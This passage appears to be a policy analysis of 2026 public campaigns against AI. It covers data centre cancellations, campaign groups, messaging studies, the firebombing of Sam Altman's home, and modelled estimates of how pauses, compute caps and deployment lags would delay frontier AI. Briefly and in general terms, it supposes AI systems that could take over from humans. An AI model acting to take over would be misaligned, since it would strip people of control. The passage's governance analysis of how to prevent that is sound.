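Estimates of the damage to developers come mostly from firms that sell information about it. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) advertises a paid report with details of each project. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) uses data from Heatmap Pro, the news site's market intelligence service. According to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026), Relae, a climate solutions company formerly called Carbon Direct, runs a public tracker of cancellations. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives Relae's latest results, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's results for the spring.

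| Compiler | Months of 2026 | What it counted | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September | Cancelled | Not stated | $130 billion |

Heatmap's total for the summer is twice Relae's for the same three months. Heatmap thinks even its own figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. News sites also introduce errors when they repeat the numbers. The summary of Johnson's article puts the projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million. This must be a mistake for $271 billion, since Relae counted $64 billion in one quarter.

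A firm that sells warnings about local opposition benefits if developers think the danger is large. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who say the danger is exaggerated, also have an interest, because they work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival forecast to technology companies and Wall Street investors. Their article advertises the forecast throughout. SemiAnalysis's clients lose money if the forecast is wrong in either direction, which is some reason to trust it, but outsiders can't inspect the full data.

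Officials stopped 11 of the 16 projects in Relae's count, seven through formal denials and four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. These are enforced limits, and Relae attributes all of them to community opposition. The broader totals of "delayed" projects are weaker evidence. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) points out that developers also lack skilled workers and electrical equipment, so campaigners can't claim every late project as a success.

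### The share of planned capacity

None of the groups that count cancellations gives the share of planned computing capacity that opposition has stopped, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Opponents stopped at least 25 projects in 2025, which together would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Heatmap puts cancellations in the first nine months of 2026 at $260 billion, more than twice the value for all of 2025. If the cost per gigawatt stayed the same, the 2026 cancellations amount to more than nine gigawatts.

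The nine gigawatts of cancelled projects equal about half of one year's expected growth in the power drawn by American data centres. S&P Global expects that figure to rise by 18 gigawatts in 2026, or 28%, to 82.3 gigawatts. But developers have asked utilities to connect more than 1,000 gigawatts of large projects, and the cancelled projects equal less than 1% of that.

The cancelled projects look too large next to one year's growth, because they would have opened over several years, and too small next to the queue, because most of the projects in it will never be built. Texas alone had requests for more than 410 gigawatts in April, nearly five times the state's record demand, and Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 gigawatts of data centre requests there as phantom. Some of the cancelled projects were phantoms too. When a county refuses to rezone land for a developer with no customer, financing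 or equipment, the developer loses little and the world's supply of computing power does not change.

The best evidence suggests that opposition has had little short-run effect on projects that are actually under way. Over the six months to June 2026, SemiAnalysis's forecast of how much capacity would be built by the end of the year changed by only about 1% for data centres that the largest technology companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those that rent out space. Those revisions include every cause of delay, so opposition can't have reduced the expected total by much. The pauses in New York and Texas came later, but Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported that construction starts were still rising rapidly.

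However, the forecast for 2026 is a poor test of the effect of opposition that year, because a data centre can take more than four years to go from land purchase to opening. SemiAnalysis expects most early-stage projects to open in 2028 or later, so refusing one now mainly affects the computing power available from 2028 onwards.

### Whether the buildings simply move

Nobody has published a count of how many rejected projects reappear elsewhere. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that large companies hold land in several places and rarely abandon a project when they lose one site. Developers often do not disclose why they chose or dropped a site, so a reliable count would be hard to make.

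A developer refused by one town can try another, but this works less well as refusals become more common. Suppose a developer has possible sites in three towns, and each town independently has a 50% chance of refusing, which is roughly the share of contested projects that Heatmap says ended in cancellation this year. All three would refuse only 12.5% of the time. If the chance of refusal rose to 80%, all three would refuse 51% of the time. The real odds are better for developers at first, since many projects meet no opposition, but refusals also spread from one town to the next, as Harpersville and Superior show. Local bans could therefore have little effect on total capacity for years and then a large one.

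Investors have begun to take that possibility seriously. Wilden (2026) reports in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* that after the midterms the energy analysts Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That is more than twice what all American data centres will draw this year, so a large part of it was probably never going to open. But developers refused elsewhere might have hoped to build in Texas or Ohio.

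Local opposition is the strongest limit the public has placed on the AI industry so far, because it has stopped companies' plans more often than any boycott, march or state law. For the capacity due to open in 2026, it has mostly changed where companies build, as sceptics argue. The New Mexico campus is the clearest exception. Oracle had money, a customer and a site, but it still faces a delay of about two years, mainly because it could not get permission for a pipeline.

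## The messages, tactics and allies of AI campaigns

Campaigns against frontier AI itself have never drawn large crowds, although a planned data centre can fill a town hall with angry neighbours. The London march of February 2026, reputedly the largest AI protest anywhere, drew nearly 300 people, according to an Extinction Rebellion text that Salleh (2026) reposted in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that a Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco a month later drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Groups this small depend heavily on choosing the right targets, messages and partners.

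### Four groups and their methods

| Group | Main demand | Whom it presses | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | An international pause on dangerous frontier AI | Mostly governments | Lawful protests, petitions, meetings with legislators |
| Stop AI | An end to the development of superintelligence | Developers in San Francisco | Protests and civil disobedience |
| ControlAI | Binding regulation in Britain, a global ban on superintelligence in the United States | Legislators | Private briefings, messages from constituents, sponsored videos |
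| Future of Life Institute | A six-month pause (2023), then a conditional ban on superintelligence (2025) | Developers and governments | Open letters, polls, grants to other groups |

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after splitting from PauseAI (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). They wanted to break the law in peaceful protests, which PauseAI forbids, and Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, says she kicked them out. A member of Stop AI's defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on a theatre stage, and in December 2025 Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Goldman also reports that the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder.

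ControlAI, which has fewer than 15 staff, relies mainly on inside advocacy. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reports that by January 2026 more than 30,000 people had used its website tools to send over 160,000 messages, about five per person, to British and American lawmakers. The messages seem to have won few supporters directly. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated five to ten signatures on ControlAI's statement.

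Paying popular video creators has given the group a far larger audience than it could reach alone. The videos on its own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### ControlAI's record in Parliament

By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, 16 months after the group started with no contacts among them. lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest. Their assessment is not independent, because they belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and includes some of its staff, and ControlAI commented on a draft. But they disclose the connection and publish their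 figures, so anyone can check the comparison.

About three people at ControlAI worked full-time on the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures. The group gained about 94 signatures a year, or 31 per full-time worker. The same calculation is possible for six of the other campaigns.

| Campaign | Politicians recruited | Duration | Staff working on Parliament | Recruits per staff member per year |
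|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
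| Results UK (global poverty) | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

The other two campaigns recruited local councillors and voters, who are too different to compare.

ControlAI did well by this measure, but Zero Hour may have done better, depending on how many staff it really had. Counting only the 93 ControlAI signatories who sit at Westminster reduces its rate to 23, which is within the range for the People's Pledge. The calculation also leaves out the colleagues who built ControlAI's website tools and worked with video creators.

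On the other hand, ControlAI had the hardest subject. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, while few politicians had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI began. ControlAI also asked for more than some of the other campaigns did. The Big Ask, for example, counted MPs who signed an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that commits them to very little.

About half of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign its statement, up from the one in three that Leticia García Martínez reported in 2025. The statement acknowledges the risk of extinction and says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. But it asks for regulation, not a ban, so signing it does not mean supporting the global prohibition that ControlAI seeks in Washington.

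The signatures have led to two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May.

ControlAI has had almost no access to the ministers who decide most British legislation. Official records from October 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. lgonza cautions that ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers rather than ministers. That choice probably explains both how it won so many signatures so quickly and why no binding rule has followed.

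### The case for and against talking about extinction

Campaigners disagree about whether to tell the public that AI could kill everyone. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares adds two practical arguments to his case for candour. Measures against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism wouldn't prevent a superintelligence, so a campaign could win them and still fail. There may also be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the one he thinks matters most.

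Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend the opposite. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of extinction warnings, then rose in August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots.

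To test their view, they surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 on 18 messages, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

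This method shows which messages people prefer but doesn't measure how many people each message would move to act. A message that comes last could still persuade someone who heard it alone. The researchers' focus groups also give a reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

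Social Change Lab published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about one kind of harm from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

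In both studies, messages about extinction did poorly at mobilising people. The studies don't show which theme works best, because the American one didn't test environmental messages. The issues that worry people most may also not be the ones that move them to act. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in Social Change Lab's research.

Other studies suggest the extinction argument can persuade people who listen to it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unchecked AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs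 and none raised it. The respondents had chosen to attend, and half already put the risk at 50% or more, so they weren't typical of the public.

About 100 people in a pilot by Wilson spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Respondents' tendency to agree probably inflates these figures.

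Some campaigners also fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Stories about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms.

The best message therefore depends on the audience and the request. A politician in a half-hour briefing can follow an unfamiliar argument, which may be why ControlAI's bluntness works in Parliament. Someone deciding whether to give up a Saturday for a march is more likely to go out of concern for her children or her job. But the petition in the British trial asked for AI regulation in general, so the trial doesn't show whether people who sign because of water use would later support a limit on training. Soares's strategic objection depends on whether they would.

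Both message studies predate Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. The huge audience for his posts shows that the topic of extinction can hold people's attention, but very few people came to OpenAI's office for the October walkout.

### When disruption helps moderates

A radical flank is the part of a movement that uses more confrontational tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest. It can draw attention to an issue and make moderates look reasonable, or it can discredit the whole movement. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gives Insulate Britain as an example of a radical flank that helped its movement, according to Transformer. The group blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab says it made insulation a prominent issue and so helped moderate groups win policy changes.

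A British experiment also found benefits from disruption. For Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, researchers collected every mainstream news article on disruptive environmental protests over two years and chose 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. They then compared the attitudes of 2,573 people who each read one of these articles with those of 649 people who read nothing. The people who read an article considered the environment more important.

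Real news coverage makes the experiment more realistic than invented stories would. But the comparison group read no article, so some of the effect may have come from reading about the environment rather than about disruption. The researchers would need a third group that read about peaceful environmental campaigns to isolate the effect of disruption. The experiment also measured opinions straight after reading. Most British people already knew and broadly accepted the case for protecting the environment, and disruption could work differently for a cause people are hearing about for the first time.

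Radicals are more likely to help moderates if the public can tell them apart. AI groups are hard to tell apart because PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names and Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI. Elmore expelled them, but her group still faced questions when someone attacked Altman's home.

### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home Altman shares with his husband and young child. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). At a July hearing,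 a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and new details emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Within 48 hours of the firebombing, police arrested two other people for shooting at the house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

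The campaign groups condemned the violence at once. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI" (Fortune, 2026). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said the suspect had joined the group's public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Moderators had warned him about one that they found ambiguous. He had never attended an event or held a role in the group. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told that it would.

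Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He thinks ignoring their concerns is more dangerous and that the existence of such groups isn't to blame for the attack.

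PauseAI makes the related argument that frightened people would act alone if there were no peaceful movements. This is plausible, but the suspect had access to a peaceful movement for two years and evidently didn't take part. One case can't show whether campaign groups prevent more violence than their warnings inspire. Transformer compares these groups with the climate movement, which has warned of a threat to civilisation for decades without provoking many attacks on oil executives.

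Campaigners can still control their own language. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn [the labs] down". Sherman said he regretted the wording.

Many strangers had no such regrets about the attack. Transformer found social media users joking about it and offering to contribute to the suspect's bail, often under their real names. A group that tries to recruit from general anger at AI billionaires may therefore also attract people who reject its commitment to non-violence.

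### Two ways to build a broad coalition

The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement has a narrow demand and a wide range of signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. They can disagree about what is wrong with AI as long as they agree that nobody should build a superintelligence yet. The statement leaves out who would enforce the ban and how, which are the questions most likely to divide them.

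The Pro-Human AI Declaration also has a wide range of supporters, but it makes much broader demands. Technologists, artists, parents, workers and faith leaders helped create it. It calls for keeping humans in charge, preventing concentrations of power, protecting human experience and liberty, and holding AI companies accountable. An actor worried about digital replicas and a researcher worried about losing control of AI can each find their concern in it. But a legislator could claim to have acted on it by making companies liable for harm to children, without limiting the training of AI models.

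Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for Humans First, thinks campaigners need this breadth. He told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will draw the crowds. He also said extinction risk comes from the same underlying problem, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives have too much power. He thinks the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence without allies.

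ControlAI rejects part of that strategy. On its page about its American work, it says it does not support policies that leave extinction risk unaddressed, and names data centre moratoriums as an example. This keeps its message clear but turns down an alliance with the movement that has blocked the most construction. ControlAI could compromise by openly supporting such a moratorium as a way to gain time, while saying that it is not enough.

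### The perils of popularity

Leicht makes the most developed argument against a mass movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, which also contains his warning about capture. He points out that useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology, whereas a movement's supporters commit themselves to specific demands and may see any change as betrayal. He argues that a movement built around halting AI at the level of GPT-4 would have an unworkable demand today. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because falling deaths showed what worked, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling in the same way.

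Leicht also thinks organised campaigning could make existing public support less credible. He attributes the Senate's 99–1 vote against blocking state AI laws partly to senators' belief that the opposition was genuine. If wealthy donors had visibly organised it, the industry could have dismissed it as astroturfing (paid campaigning disguised as a spontaneous public response). Officials might then also distrust independent experts, because many receive money from the same donors as the protesters.

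He recommends narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as young people, artists or workers. His model is Encode, the youth organisation that co-sponsored SB 53. That law shows that such groups can win legislation, though it is likely to be mild.

Some readers objected that Leicht wanted to keep the public out of a decision about its own survival. He replied that he welcomes public engagement and opposes only strategic efforts to manufacture it. That distinction is hard to apply, because almost every successful movement had organisers and donors. Another reader doubted that changing demands must weaken a movement, since many Brexit campaigners later regrouped around new goals. The reader added that movements with ever-expanding goals seldom produce good policy, which supports Leicht's larger point.

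McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI whether or not safety advocates are involved, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. Transformer adds that extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so the issue may need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all.

Even some movement-builders fear polarisation. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI's American branch, saw climate change become a partisan issue in the United States and says the same must be avoided with AI "at all costs". Liberals and conservatives already differ in how much they worry about AI ending humanity, but that gap opened while AI protests drew a few hundred people at most, so a mass movement can't have caused it. Statements by party leaders are a more likely cause, and campaigners can't prevent those by staying quiet.

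Leicht's prediction about astroturfing has partly come true. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed warnings about AI as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money", and sceptics made similar accusations about Coxon's resignation. Such critics can correctly point out that the Future of Life Institute supports PauseAI. Senators from both parties still responded to Coxon within days. Damage to experts' credibility would be harder to detect, because officials seldom explain why they stop talking to a researcher.

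## Whether restrictions won by public pressure would slow frontier AI

Even if campaigners win the restriction they asked for, it might delay the AI abilities they fear only slightly. The length of the delay depends largely on where developers can move the restricted work and how soon the restriction takes effect.

### Where restricted work can go

Stopping one American developer would probably delay frontier AI by only a few months, because its rivals are rarely further behind than that. A federal law would cover all American developers, but not those in China. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

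Open-weight models are even harder to restrict, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, and neither the developer nor a government can then take them back. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they lag behind closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. An open model's lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index of AI ability. On 3 December, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows between releases, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

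Other measures put open models further behind. On Epoch AI's own index, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions but 8–10 months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. On any of these figures, a law that stopped companies from selling a new ability would keep it from the public for less than a year, unless the law also covered open models.

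Developers also use models that they haven't released. Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A ban on releasing new models would still let developers use unreleased models to help build the next ones. The most capable systems could keep improving for a year while the public saw nothing new. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule for internal use. A developer would file a fingerprint of a new model's weights with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90.

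### Why a six-week delay gains two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, has a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland, who reported the estimate on 1 December, thinks it is slightly too low.

The estimate comes from a computer model in which AI speeds up AI research by doing a growing share of it. The forecasters use the model to compare when AI would reach a milestone with and without a restriction. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, the forecasters report the median result across a wide range of values.

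The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one stage of training and did not stop its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks running experiments, improving their methods and working with the models they already have. When pretraining starts in January, it can use what they have learned since November, so the resulting model should be better than one started in November. annawang calls this stored-up progress an "algorithmic overhang". On this estimate, Anthropic loses only two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks.

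The same group's model gives much longer delays for restrictions that affect research directly.

| Restriction | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model in AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months to the same milestone | Lifland |
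| Waiting 60 days | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year to the rapid, AI-driven phase of progress | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period has more effect than a single postponement because it applies to every new model. But as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the research itself. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research on new capabilities and 19% to serve customers. Their cap would force the company to move most of that 64% to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean doubt that even a year's delay would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would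 use the time to set up a more durable system.

The ranking of these restrictions is more reliable than the estimates in days. All the estimates rely on one group's model, and that group wants a slowdown. They also depend on how much AI already speeds up research. If it helps less than the group thinks, delaying the use of new models in research would achieve less, and postponing a pretraining run might matter more.

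### Past campaigns and current forecasts

The table shows roughly how long some successful campaigns took to win their first major restriction.

| Campaign | Start | First major restriction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in Kazakhstan | February 1989 | Decree closing the site, August 1991 | 2.5 years |
| GM crops in Europe | Autumn 1996 | Five governments' pledge to block approvals, June 1999 | Under 3 years |
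| CFC aerosols in the United States | 1974 | National ban, late 1970s | 3–5 years |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | 1954 | Treaty, August 1963 | 9 years |
| Nuclear power in Germany | 1970s | Phase-out decided between 1998 and 2005 | 20 years or more |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, all say that AI will probably overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. A campaign that started now would have about 13 months until the end of 2027, less than half the time the fastest campaign in the table took.

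AI campaigners, however, have been at work since the pause letter of March 2023. By the end of 2027 they will have had nearly five years, longer than the campaign against GM crops needed. But the table includes only campaigns that won something, and the AI campaign's current plans are slow. Irreplaceable aims for binding federal rules by 2030, and blocking a data centre today mainly reduces the computing power available from 2028. If the forecast is right, both would take effect after AI had begun to replace the people who build it.

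The forecast could easily be wrong. Until recently, even the most bullish member of the group gave only a 50% chance of such AI before 2029. They changed their minds because the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other views. The researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many people are sceptical of such dates.

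A late restriction could still be useful. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing down matters most near the end of AI development, when systems are more dangerous and can also help more with safety research. It recommends testing the rules and inspections early, so that governments can tighten them quickly. Campaigners might therefore do better to win a weak but adjustable limit in 2027 than a perfect one in 2030.

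### The objection that China would continue

Amodei supports a slower pace but rejects a halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". On this argument, a campaign that stopped only American developers would leave the danger in place and give the Chinese government more power. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter from lab employees, also named competition between countries as an obstacle to slowing down alone.

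The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could halt temporarily without losing its lead. It puts that lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy during a halt, and the United States could start again if China got too close.

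That estimate may exaggerate China's dependence. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) points out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, attributes the earlier model's gains to its own designs. The company has an interest in saying so, and the new defences have been tested for only two months. But if Chinese developers need less help than the AI Futures Project thinks, the United States has less than a year.

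*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) offers a different reply, based on chips. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this could make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. The lab could therefore match its competitor's speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

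But a strict limit would eliminate that advantage. Suppose the Chinese lab has 100 units of computing power and the American lab has 350. A 15% cap would leave the American lab 52.5 units for research on new capabilities. If the Chinese lab divided its computing power like the company in Larsen and Dean's example, it would have 64 units for this research and would do it slightly faster. The American cap would have to be about 18% to keep the two labs level.

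The chip advantage also depends on keeping advanced chips out of China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants Congress to pass the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. But chip controls don't protect finished models. Parrack warns that Chinese spies could wipe out much of the American lead overnight by stealing model weights, and that American labs are not on course to stop them. This strengthens the case for slowing down while labs improve their security, since any more powerful model they build before then could also be stolen.

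### What an agreement would require

Lifland wants a deal with China because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Each side would have to check how the other was using its computers. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that developers regularly report how much computing power they use for research, safety and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. He argues that almost any limit on AI research needs such checks, because a developer could otherwise break the rules on unmonitored computers.

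Auditors inside American companies could probably enforce a domestic limit, but governments have more ways to cheat on an international agreement, such as building secret data centres. The AI Futures Project suggests monitoring data centre networks and limiting the computing power outside the agreement before it starts. If the two countries had to stop without such preparation, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips. If the agreement then collapsed, both sides could use the idle chips to advance very quickly.

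Verification will only work if each government wants to keep the agreement. Suppose there is a 10% chance that racing ahead will cause a catastrophe for both countries, and that a government values winning the race at 1, losing it at 0 and a joint halt at 0.6. If it values a catastrophe at −1, secretly racing while the other side has stopped is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it will cheat if it can. If it values a catastrophe at −5, cheating is worth only 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the joint halt is better. It would still race if it thought the other side was racing, because stopping alone would not remove the danger. Two governments that fear the technology this much therefore need a reliable way to check on each other, even though they can do without mutual trust.

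Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how close China's leaders are to the second position. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI to be safe. The clearest sign of shared concern is that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote. The hotline could help both governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't limit what either can train.

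### Public opinion in China

The available polls suggest that Chinese people are much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 80% of Chinese respondents said they were excited about products and services that use AI, compared with 34% of Americans. But online polls in China over-represent educated city dwellers, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. The survey question was also about products, so the answers don't show whether people would support a limit on superintelligence.

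Chinese citizens who wanted such a limit would have few ways to demand it. They can't vote out the national government, which also restricts independent campaign groups. But officials do worry about unrest. In late 2022 the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks of street protests, although the economic damage and the spread of the virus were also reasons to drop them. Those restrictions disrupted daily life, whereas most people don't see frontier models being trained. Mass unemployment caused by AI would be more likely to lead to protests, and the government could respond by protecting jobs without slowing research.

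Kazakhstan's campaign against nuclear tests shows that protest can influence a one-party state, but it began after Gorbachev had relaxed censorship. American campaigners therefore can't count on a matching movement in China. Their best chance of affecting Chinese AI development is probably to persuade the US government to offer a deal that Chinese leaders want for their own reasons.

### Rules that miss dangerous training

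Public complaints tend to produce rules that restrict products but not training, such as Europe's ban on nudification apps. Restricting popular uses could speed up research for a while by freeing computing power. The company in Larsen and Dean's example uses 19% of its computing power to serve customers. If new rules cut that in half and the company moved the spare chips to research on new capabilities, the research share would rise from 64% to 73.5%. A boycott would also free chips that had been serving customers. The lost revenue might later slow the company by leaving it less money for chips. The AI Futures Project's simplest plan for a pause would instead make developers use all their computing power to serve customers.

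Rules about training can also fail to limit how capable models become. Jakub Pachocki has proposed a limit on how well a model predicts text. Larsen and colleagues note that a developer could stay within it by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, because that model would score badly on ordinary text. The limit also wouldn't cover improvements that developers make after pretraining.

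elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap on research computing with a rule that developers use only older models for AI research. The cap would slow progress at once, and the rule on older models would have more effect later. Neither makes a good slogan. A mass campaign that wants to slow frontier AI therefore needs experts who can turn its demand into a rule of this kind, and enough political strength to stop legislators from settling for an easier one.

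### Stigma instead of law

Public disapproval might slow AI without any law. If people came to see frontier research as shameful, talented graduates might choose other careers, investors might put their money elsewhere, and suppliers might refuse to work with developers. AI researchers could be especially sensitive to this, because they are used to high status and have skills that other industries want. Unlike a rule binding one developer, stigma would still affect a researcher who moved to another company. Stigma could also make laws easier to pass, as moral disgust did with human cloning.

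Biotechnology offers some precedent, as protest led German pharmaceutical firms to move money away from domestic projects. But Anthropic's record share offering and the small number of resignations after September's warnings suggest that frontier AI is not yet losing investment or staff.

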